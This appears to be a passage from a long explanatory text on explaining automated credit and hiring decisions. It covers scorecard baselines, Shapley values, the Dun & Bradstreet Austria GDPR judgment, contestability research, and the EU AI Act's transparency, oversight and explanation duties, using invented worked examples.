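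An invented scorecard has a pass mark of 130. An applicant gets 30 of 80 points for payment history, 45 of 60 for debt and 20 of 50 for length of credit history. The total of 95 is 35 points below the pass mark. The table shows the applicant's shortfalls against four baselines, with each baseline's points in brackets.

| Baseline | Payment history | Debt | Length of history | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
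| Maximum points (80, 60, 50) | 50 | 15 | 30 | Payment history |
| Average approved applicant (55, 55, 48) | 25 | 10 | 28 | Length of history |
| Average applicant at or just above the pass mark (48, 50, 34) | 18 | 5 | 14 | Payment history |
| Average of all applicants (41, 46, 38) | 11 | 1 | 18 | Length of history |

The applicant and the scorecard are the same in every row, but the first reason changes. Comparing the applicant's scores with the maximum shows where the applicant lost the most points. This tends to pick out factors that carry many points, even if successful applicants rarely get them all. Comparing the applicant with approved applicants shows how the applicant differs from people who got credit. In this example, nearly all approved applicants have long credit histories, so a short one stands out.

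The official interpretation describes only the last two methods in the table, but it accepts any other that produces substantially similar results. For this applicant, those two methods give different orders. Comparison with the maximum matches one of them, and comparison with the average approved applicant matches the other. A lender could therefore defend either order, but it would need to show that its method gives similar results for applicants in general.

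If a scorecard has only three factors, the lender can avoid the problem by listing them all. If it has 20, the choice of baseline can determine which four the lender discloses. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, but whether a factor is a principal reason can depend on the baseline.

Addressing the first reason would also not necessarily get the applicant approved. Full points for length of history would raise this applicant's score only to 125, while full points for payment history would raise it to 145. A counterfactual explanation would show this difference, but Regulation B does not require one.

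### Models that do not add up points

On a scorecard, a factor that takes 25 points off an applicant's score does so whatever else is in the application. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A missed payment may matter more for someone with large debts, for instance, so it has no fixed point value to compare with those of other factors.

Shapley values extend the scorecard method to such models. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players, and SHAP takes its name from them. The calculation starts with the baseline applicant and changes one factor at a time to the real applicant's value, recording how much the score moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the factors and averages the results. For factor i, the formula is:

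φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The number of factors is n, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that does not include i. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the real applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

On the scorecard, the order makes no difference. Against the average approved applicant, the Shapley values are −25, −10 and −28, which are the shortfalls with a minus sign. They add up to −63, the difference between the applicant's 95 points and the baseline's 158. Against the maximum, they are −50, −15 and −30. The lender therefore still has to choose between the same baselines when using Shapley values. In practice, the baseline is often a sample of the training data, and a developer who accepts the software's default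 may not realise that it affects the reasons refused applicants are given.

Methods can give different results even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a learned model works like the scorecard but subtracts another 8 points when payment history and debt are both weak. The applicant now scores 87, which is 71 points below the average approved applicant. The table compares three ways of dividing the 71 points.

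| Method | Payment history | Debt | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsen one factor of the approved applicant | 25 | 10 | 28 | 63 |
| Improve one factor of the refused applicant | 33 | 18 | 28 | 79 |
| Shapley values | 29 | 14 | 28 | 71 |

Worsening one factor at a time misses the extra 8 points, because they are lost only when both factors are weak. Improving one factor at a time counts them twice. Shapley values split them equally between the two factors, which gives the right total. Every number in the table is calculated correctly, but one method ranks length of history first and the other two rank payment history first. An equal split is a sensible convention, but nothing in the model shows that payment history actually accounts for 4 of the 8 points.

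Related factors cause another disagreement. People with long credit histories tend to be older, so changing age or length of history alone can produce an unrealistic applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit. Some versions of the calculation avoid this by filling in values that usually occur together. But they can then assign part of the score to a factor the model doesn't use, because it is related to one the model does use. A lender that copied this factor into its letter would break the rule that reasons must come from factors actually scored.

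With 20 factors there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so software often uses random samples or shortcuts to save computing time. LIME also uses random samples, so its results can change from run to run. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree about which features matter most, and that data scientists tend to choose between them by rules of thumb. A lender could do better by fixing the method and baseline in its requirements before anyone sees the results.

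### Explaining a complex model or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others should not use black-box models for important decisions, because an explanation produced after the fact can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. Rudin recommends models that people can follow directly, such as scorecards or short lists of rules.

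Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data in which each column already means something, as is usual in lending. Some evidence comes from a 2018 contest in which FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, asked teams to build a complex model of who would repay a home-equity loan and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019) report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* that the kinds of model the team tried differed in accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

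Lenders who prefer complex models reply that these models can earn them more and let them approve more good customers. The bank in Asia that pre-approved card customers with a complex model would probably not have accepted Rudin's advice. A difference of 1 per cent can be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers. One contest on one dataset can't show that complex models never help, especially with newer data such as detailed bank transaction records.

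Researchers have also questioned how bad after-the-fact explanations are. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools on credit models. Some tools could reliably identify important factors behind refusals, even for complex models, but others did worse and no tool was best at everything. A lender needs only the principal reasons for its refusal letters, so an explanation can be good enough without reproducing the whole model, but the results do not justify using just any available tool.

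As a compromise, developers can constrain a complex model so that, for example, more missed payments never improve the score. The finance developer in Vogelsang and Borg's study used similar constraints.

Rudin's argument is strongest on faithfulness. An examiner can check every point on a scorecard by hand, without having to estimate how well an explanation matches the model. If an interpretable model is about as accurate as one that isn't, there seems to be little reason for a lender to prefer the latter. But even the scorecard in the example, which is as interpretable as a model can be, gives two different first reasons depending on the comparison used. Interpretability makes clear how the score was calculated, but it doesn't settle which comparison to use.

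### The lender, the loan officer and the applicant

The lender needs to know whether its explanations are right across all applications. It has to validate both the model and the method that selects the reasons, and show examiners how they work. It could test the reasons by taking past refusals, setting the factors named in each letter to their baseline values, and checking that the score rises more than when it does the same to an equal number of other factors. It could also count how often the two official baselines lead to different letters.

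Lenders also check their models for discrimination, which the reasons given to individual applicants can't reveal. "Length of credit history" may be an accurate reason in every letter a lender sends, even if the factor excludes recent immigrants far more often than other people who are equally likely to repay. To detect this, the lender has to compare groups of applicants. It also has to look for other models that predict as well with smaller differences between groups.

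The end of the effects test weakens the legal case for such checks, though ECOA still bans intentional discrimination. Two companies and two nonprofit groups have sued the CFPB over the change, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). One of the companies, BLDS, does statistical analyses for financial institutions, so it also has a business interest in the case.

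The groups and companies didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The last written arguments are due by 12 January 2027, according to a later post by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects the losing side to appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). For now, a lender could drop a fairness-analysis requirement it had adopted only because of the effects test, but it must still send the letters.

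The loan officer needs the reasons for the decision on a single application, preferably before talking to the customer. Reason codes are little help to an officer who hopes to turn the refusal into an approval. Codes such as "length of history" and "payment history" don't show that the applicant is 35 points short, or which change would be enough.

When an officer makes part of the decision, the reasons must include the officer's. If an application passes the scorecard but an officer refuses it, the letter must list what the officer looked at. If the score falls in a grey area and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the officer. The lender's software therefore has to record which stage led to the refusal and collect officers' reasons when they decide, because SHAP can't recover those reasons later.

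The applicant needs to know whether the lender made a mistake and what to do next. Applicants refused for "length of history" can do little except wait, but if the stated reason is "payment history", they can check for a payment wrongly recorded as missed. If length ranks first under the baseline and the letter gives only one reason, an applicant with an error in their payment record may never look for it. This is a good argument for listing every factor with a large shortfall under any reasonable baseline, up to about four.

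The letter may contain a second list that looks like the ECOA reasons. If the lender used a credit score from a reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the agency's score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. For example, a person with a good credit score could be refused because of low income, which might appear only among the ECOA reasons. The lender can't substitute one list for the other, but it doesn't have to check that applicants can tell them apart.

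Neither list has to include the pass mark, the points for each factor or the baseline, so an applicant can't recalculate the result. People in the European Union have a right to information about how an automated credit score was produced, which may require lenders to disclose more. An American applicant who doubts the reasons usually has to rely on the lender's own validation, or on an examiner or court that can demand to see it.

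## A refused phone contract in Austria: explaining an automated credit score

An American lender has to name its principal reasons for refusing credit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much less specific. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers long disagreed about what a company had to disclose. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month.

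### The dispute

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment showed that her credit was not good enough. The operator had obtained the assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which specialises in credit assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told CK.

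D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this explanation was not enough. For example, suppose D&B rated three facts about each customer from 0 to 100 and took the average. If CK got 80 for her date of birth, 10 for her address and 60 for her sex, her score would be 150 / 3 = 50. Knowing only that the three facts counted equally, she couldn't tell that her address had lowered her score.

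The ruling became final, but D&B gave CK no more information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what D&B should hand over. The expert said D&B should provide CK's personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone receives the same value. The expert also said D&B should supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

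The Vienna court had good reason to want information that CK could check, because the score D&B had disclosed to her suggested very good credit, while the assessment used against her implied that she couldn't afford ten euros a month. In 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice what information D&B had to give her.

### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

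The operator refused the contract but had no part in calculating the score, so CK would learn little by asking it. D&B, in turn, could say that it only supplied the score. The Court of Justice had dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), the court ruled that Article 22 can apply to a score from an outside agency if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The seller of a score can therefore be the one that makes the automated decision and has to explain it.

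This test depends on what the client does with the score, which the seller may not know. One operator may automatically refuse everyone who scores below 60, while another has employees who weigh the score against other evidence. The same score could count as an automated decision at the first operator but not at the second. To find out its duties, a seller has to ask its clients how they use its scores. Otherwise, it has to prepare an explanation for every score.

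### How the Court reached its answer

The Court of Justice began with the wording, which differs between language versions. The Dutch version refers to "useful" information and the Romanian to "relevant" information, while the English "meaningful" can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both useful and intelligible. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic", and both words appear in the final ruling.

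The Court then reasoned that the right's main purpose in automated decisions is to let people use their rights under Article 22, and that someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

Article 12 of the GDPR also requires companies to communicate in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people could not use it even if it contained all the facts. Companies must meet the standard even when their systems are complex.

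D&B must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Because of the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful to the calculation used in her case, so neither a general account of how credit scoring works nor a clear account of a different calculation would be enough. If the Vienna court finds that the operator received a different assessment from the one CK saw, she is entitled to see the one the operator received, and D&B must explain the difference.

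The Court also suggested that the Vienna judges could find an explanation sufficient if it showed how far different personal data would have changed the result. It did not make such counterfactual explanations compulsory. In the invented example, if the operator requires a score of 60, D&B could tell CK that an address rated 40 would have been enough, since (80 + 40 + 60) / 3 = 60. She would then know that her address decided the outcome.

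### Trade secrets

D&B can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it can no longer decide the question itself. Under the Court of Justice's procedure, the company gives the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list.

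Protecting secrets can't justify refusing all information. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't decide the outcome in advance when EU law requires someone to weigh each case.

This procedure may also help with the Vienna court's worry that a company could invent an explanation. An authority that has both the formula and the short, readable account can compare them, which CK can't do without seeing the formula. However, the Court required companies to hand over information only when they claim it is protected. A company that makes no such claim and sends a plausible but false explanation might avoid this check, unless the authority uses its general power to demand information.

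### Turning the judgment into a specification

The judgment gives D&B clearer guidance on what to write than the phrase "meaningful information" did. The table lists what an answer to CK would have to contain and what a developer would still have to decide.

| Content of the answer | Basis | What the Court left open |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data D&B used | CK's general right to see her data | Whether she may also see the statistics D&B combined with them |
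| The assessment the operator received | The same right | Little, if the Vienna court finds that D&B withheld it |
| How D&B got from the data to that assessment | "Procedure and principles actually applied" | Whether to include the weight of each factor |
| Why it differs from the score she saw | The same phrase | How much detail is enough |
| How other data would have changed the result | A suggestion to the Vienna court | Whether to include this, and which changes to describe |
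| What the score means for her and its likely consequences | The text of Article 15(1)(h) | Almost everything, as the Vienna court didn't ask |

The expert's formula is missing from the table. The Court ruled that sending the formula alone is not enough, but left open whether an authority could order D&B to add it. It also did not say how to test whether a typical customer understands the answer.

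A specification could fill these gaps with a requirement like this one, in which the figures are illustrative: "Within one month of a request, the seller shall send the person a letter of at most two pages. The letter shall list each item of personal data used, its effect on the score, and the smallest change in each item that would have changed the outcome." One month is the GDPR's normal time limit.

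This requirement needs two acceptance criteria. For understanding, 36 of 40 adults without financial training should be able to tell from a sample letter which of three data errors is worth correcting. For faithfulness, the seller should rerun its system with the changes named in 500 past letters, and the outcome should change as stated every time.

### What the seller, the operator and CK each knew

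In the invented example, D&B can tell CK how her score of 50 would change with a different address rating, and the operator can tell her that she was ten points short of the 60 it requires. Neither can tell her by itself that an address rated 40 would have got her the contract. The Court did not have to resolve this, because it described the "result" that D&B must explain as something like a credit profile, rather than the phone contract CK wanted.

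As the client, the operator mainly wants evidence that low scores predict unpaid phone bills and that it isn't turning away good customers. But its sales staff have to deal with people like CK, and they can't tell from the score alone whether a mistake in the data caused the refusal or whether a payslip would change the decision.

An operator could deal with this when it buys the scores by requiring the seller to supply the main factors with each score and to answer customers' questions within a fixed time. In return, the operator could give the seller its pass mark. It should also keep a copy of every assessment it receives. Otherwise, if a customer presents a good score from the seller, the operator may be unable to show which assessment it relied on.

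### After the judgment

The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so the national court still decides the dispute, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies two weeks after the judgment. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that answers must address the individual's case. Companies that claim trade secrecy may have to show their information to the authority, and companies that fail to answer properly risk a fine.

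This is stricter than some earlier rulings. Górski describes decisions by an Amsterdam appeals court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court that accepted global explanations, so companies had to disclose only the weights they used across all cases. A global weight is the same for everyone, so it would not show CK that her address had received only 10 points.

Courts have since applied the judgment in several cases. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the Federal Administrative Court held that trade secrets can't override data protection rights unless the two are properly weighed against each other. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent. The Austrian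 authority also relied on the SCHUFA ruling to find that the credit agency KSV1870 had acted unlawfully when its fully automated scoring led to a consumer being denied an energy contract.

In June 2026, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited what people can obtain through their general right to see their data. A man had asked a credit agency for the statistics behind his score, arguing that they were personal data because the agency had linked them to his age and place of residence. The court disagreed because general statistics may be the same for many people and don't become personal data just because an agency uses them to score someone. It did not decide whether the agency had to disclose them under Article 15(1)(h). So CK could demand the address D&B had recorded for her, but perhaps not the statistics that gave that address a low rating.

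Borrowers have had a further right since 20 November 2026, when the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. Article 18(8) entitles them to ask the lender for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision. A lender that buys scores therefore needs to know enough about them to explain them. A plain phone contract like CK's probably falls outside the directive, because it isn't a loan.

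The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One amendment would have made it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception in Article 22, even where a human could have made the decision. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included this change.

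The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and negotiations between the two will follow, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until then, companies can't be sure that Article 22 will stay as it is.

### Can an explanation reveal a wrong decision?

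The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions. Several papers from 2026 argue that the usual technical explanations are poorly suited to this. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for a few facts about a person that are enough to keep the model's decision almost always the same when other facts about them change.

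People can compare such explanations with common sense. Suppose CK learns that a customer just like her, but living across the street, would have got the contract. If two people this similar should receive the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the neighbour's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, even if a person's intuition is correct, a conflict with it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near that person's case. Most models do, so the conflict is weak evidence against any particular decision.

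They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Wrong data.** If D&B has recorded an old address and the correct one would change the outcome, the decision should change.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, so they could have ended up with a different model of about the same accuracy. Suppose they train 100 such models, and 70 refuse CK while 30 accept her. Whichever answer her data really support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. A model picked from them at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her.
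- **Facts the model never considered.** CK might have paid every phone bill on time for ten years.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have a right to this evidence under the GDPR. The right to express a view could cover submitting new facts, and the right to an explanation could include testing a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. This goes further than the Court, which suggested telling people about the effect of different data but did not mention letting them run the system. The researchers acknowledge that companies would have to train several models, read people's submissions and perhaps expose trade secrets, but reply that the right to contest is otherwise meaningless and that a company unable to support it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

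*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard for evidence that triggers a review than for evidence that overturns a decision. A counterfactual can meet the lower standard. If CK learned that D&B would have given a man with otherwise identical data a passing score, she would have an excellent reason to demand a review, even without proof that she would pay her bills. This answers part of the objection well, because the GDPR already gives her a right to human intervention, and the reviewer can look for stronger evidence.

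CK would still have to receive the right counterfactual, because many can be true at once and D&B could mention her address but leave out her sex. A single counterfactual rarely helps both with making a complaint and with doing better next time, because the most useful ones for a complaint often concern things a person can't change, such as sex or age.

Discrimination is harder to rule out when it depends on a combination of features. In Huang and Grote's example, a job applicant who is a woman and isn't white might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but would get an interview if she were both. Someone has to check the combinations too, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data, because a bank can more easily show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.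 The Court's separate right of access to personal data already allows this.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The company would have to limit the number of questions, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. The researchers leave open how much it is reasonable to spend on case workers.

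A counterfactual may also stop being true over time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who follows a bank's advice but is two years older by the time she has done so. If the model is complex, the advice may no longer hold. This matters less to someone contesting a past decision, because the company can rerun the system with the data it had then.

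LIME and SHAP only approximate a model, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a person who challenges their explanations isn't challenging the model itself. This objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual that the company has checked by running the actual system with the changed data, because that counterfactual is true of the model, although it may still be unhelpful or selective.

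### Explanation or justification

Górski goes furthest, arguing that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction" in which companies formally comply but customers learn nothing they can use. He wants companies to justify their decisions with the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. People expect a judge to give reasons for a decision, not to describe which neurons fired during the case. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than cite the expert's opinion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on an outside score should meet a similar standard.

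This is a fair criticism of CK's operator, which could point only to D&B's score. But a justification can also mislead. The operator could write a persuasive letter about CK's finances even if her address had decided the score. The Court guards against this by requiring the principles "actually applied". A justification should therefore supplement a faithful account of the system, not replace it.

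Other researchers try to make technical explanations fit the law. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's explanation duties into properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity, then ranks explanation methods by them. The ranking could help D&B choose a tool, but it can't show that CK will be able to use the explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with arguing in 2017 that an accurate account of which factors mattered is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

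A case worker would quickly cost more than the operator earns from a contract worth 120 euros a year. It would be cheaper for D&B to calculate automatically how each item of CK's data affected her score, and for the operator to let an employee overrule the score if CK proves that she pays her bills.

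## The EU AI Act: separate duties towards deployers and affected people

CK had a right to an explanation because an automated score alone could determine whether she got a phone contract. When software ranks job applicants, a recruiter often still chooses whom to interview, so the GDPR's right to information may not apply. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers these cases too, and requires the company that sells the software to make it understandable to the organisation that uses it.

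An invented example illustrates who has which duties to whom under the Act. A vendor (the "provider") sells a ranking tool to a supermarket chain (the "deployer"), which receives 400 applications for a warehouse supervisor job. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and ranks them by score. The recruiter reads the top 40 and invites ten people to interviews. One applicant scores 41 and ranks 212th, mainly because she spent two years out of work to care for her father. She receives a rejection by email.

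### How the Act decides that a system is high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. While preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. One example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this category in July 2026. Software that only assists users or improves performance doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to motor vehicles and aircraft, and the EU has to write similar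 requirements into the laws for those products.

A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Article 6(2) refers to a list in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes CV-sorting software. The classification depends little on the technology, so the same text-matching model could be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but free of requirements when it ranks recipes.

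According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, such systems need regulating because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. This reason concerns affected people, such as rejected applicants. But most of the Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems benefit the deployer, and affected people's right to an explanation entered the law "relatively quietly", according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

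Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk category if they do only minor work, such as a preparatory task for a human's assessment. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 largely rule out this exemption for vendors who say that their tool merely prepares a recruiter's decision, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Pointing a recruiter to relevant data could be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role". A tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* adds that the exemptions must be read narrowly.

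Under the guidelines, software that chooses the qualifications for a job description is high-risk, but software that writes the description from qualifications a human has chosen may be exempt. Software that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advert is not high-risk.

Whether a tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act depends largely on the purpose its provider states, in sales material as well as in technical documents. If a vendor advertises a general text-scoring tool and doesn't exclude hiring, the tool is high-risk. A hiring vendor can therefore work out its duties under the Act before it has any clients, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling on the GDPR, a seller's duties depend on how heavily its client relies on the score.

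A deployer can also become a provider. If the supermarket chain set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would probably take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original supplier would then have to hand over technical documents and describe known failures, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### What each party must receive

| Who | What they receive | From whom | Article |
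|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The information and technical access it needs to comply, if it builds on another company's model | The model's supplier, under a written agreement | 25 |
| Employer | A tool whose output it can interpret, with instructions for use | The vendor | 13 |
| Recruiter | The means to understand the tool's limits, interpret its scores and override its ranking | The vendor, partly through the employer | 14 |
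| Rejected applicant | Notice that the employer uses the tool and, on request, an explanation of the decision | The employer | 26 and 86 |

Many vendors build hiring tools on a language model that another company trained. A vendor that knows nothing about the model's training or weaknesses can't describe them to an employer. Vendors should therefore agree with that company on what information they will receive before they build the tool.

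Applicants need the notice as much as the explanation, because someone who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to ask about it. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists the duty to give this notice, along with a duty to inform workers and their representatives before an employer uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

### Article 13: what the employer can demand

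The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The vendor must supply instructions that the deployer can understand. For the ranking tool, these would have to cover at least:

- its intended purpose, such as ranking applicants for jobs in shops and warehouses
- its tested accuracy, and how the vendor measured it
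- known circumstances that reduce accuracy, such as CVs in the form of scanned images
- foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination
- the measures that let a recruiter oversee it
- the maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to store and read its logs

Many vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study gave public buyers no performance results, which would be illegal under Article 13.

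An employer can arguably "interpret" an applicant's score if it knows what the score means, even if it doesn't know why the applicant got it. A score of 41 could mean a 41 per cent chance of doing well in the job, a better application than 41 per cent of the others, or a 41 per cent match with the words in the advert, and the instructions have to make clear which. Article 13 also mentions information that helps explain outputs, but the instructions need only describe the system's ability to provide it "where applicable". A vendor whose tool can't explain individual scores may claim that this item doesn't apply.

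Article 13 therefore guarantees a global explanation but perhaps not a local one. The employer could argue that nobody can use a ranking "appropriately" without some idea of what produced it, and for a hiring tool this seems the better reading. But that reading depends on the word "sufficiently", which the article doesn't define.

The instructions must describe the system's performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". A vendor would probably struggle to justify leaving this out for a hiring tool. A supermarket chain that wants to avoid discrimination needs to know whether the tool ranks women with career breaks lower than equally capable men.

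### Article 14: what the recruiter must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the same Commission edition, concerns the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The vendor must supply the system so that these people can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse that output. The vendor can build the necessary measures into the system or tell the deployer which ones to adopt.

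The recruiter in the example can override any ranking he disagrees with, but he reads only the top 40 applications. He will therefore never override the rankings of the other 360 people, including the applicant in 212th place.

The vendor could deal with this by having the tool add some randomly chosen applications from further down the list, without showing their rank. If 18 of the 360 deserved a place in the top 40, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. A sample of 60 would contain at least one about 97 per cent of the time, but the recruiter would have to read 100 applications instead of 40. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but the vendor and the employer can't work out from that requirement which of these samples is large enough.

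Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. This requirement is limited to awareness. A warning above the ranking might be enough to make a recruiter aware of the bias, but he could still follow the list because he has only one afternoon for 400 applications. Researchers have separately tested with doctors whether explanations reduce over-reliance.

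A requirement could measure the recruiters' behaviour instead of their awareness. For example, the vendor could show recruiters 50 ranked applications, ten of which the tool had misjudged because it failed to read a page of the CV. The tool would pass if recruiters corrected at least eight of those ten and left at least 36 of the other 40 unchanged. The second threshold is needed because a recruiter who distrusted every ranking would meet the first.

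The employer's duties include training. The July amendment weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must support their staff's knowledge of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level of it. When the Commission proposed weakening the duty, it said the separate training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain.

### Article 86: what the applicant can ask for

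Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the applicant can ask the employer to explain, in a clear and useful way, what part the tool played in her rejection (the "role of the AI system") and what the rejection mainly rested on (the "main elements of the decision"). The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers every area in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient can't use it to ask about the AI in a surgical robot.

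The employer might send either of these invented replies:

- "We use software to help us sort applications. Other candidates' experience was a closer match for this role."
- "Our software ranked you 212th of 400 applicants, and our recruiter read only the first 40. The main reason for your rank was a gap in your employment between 2022 and 2024."

The second reply is far more useful because it tells the applicant that no human considered her application and what she would have to contest. The employer arguably has to disclose the lack of human review when explaining the "role of the AI system", because the ranking ended her chances. Whether it must also disclose the employment gap is less certain. An employer could argue that the "main elements of the decision" are its own reasons for choosing other people, not the factors inside the tool.

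The fuller reply better serves the purpose of the right, because the first would not help people challenge a decision or seek redress. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium) similarly says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

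Article 86 also sets no deadline or format for the explanation and doesn't test whether people understand it. It applies only where no other EU law provides the right. The applicant's rejection may count as automated because the recruiter never read her application. If so, the GDPR would give her much the same right as CK. Someone ranked 30th whom the recruiter rejected after reading the application would probably need Article 86. The employer therefore has to record which applications a human actually considered.

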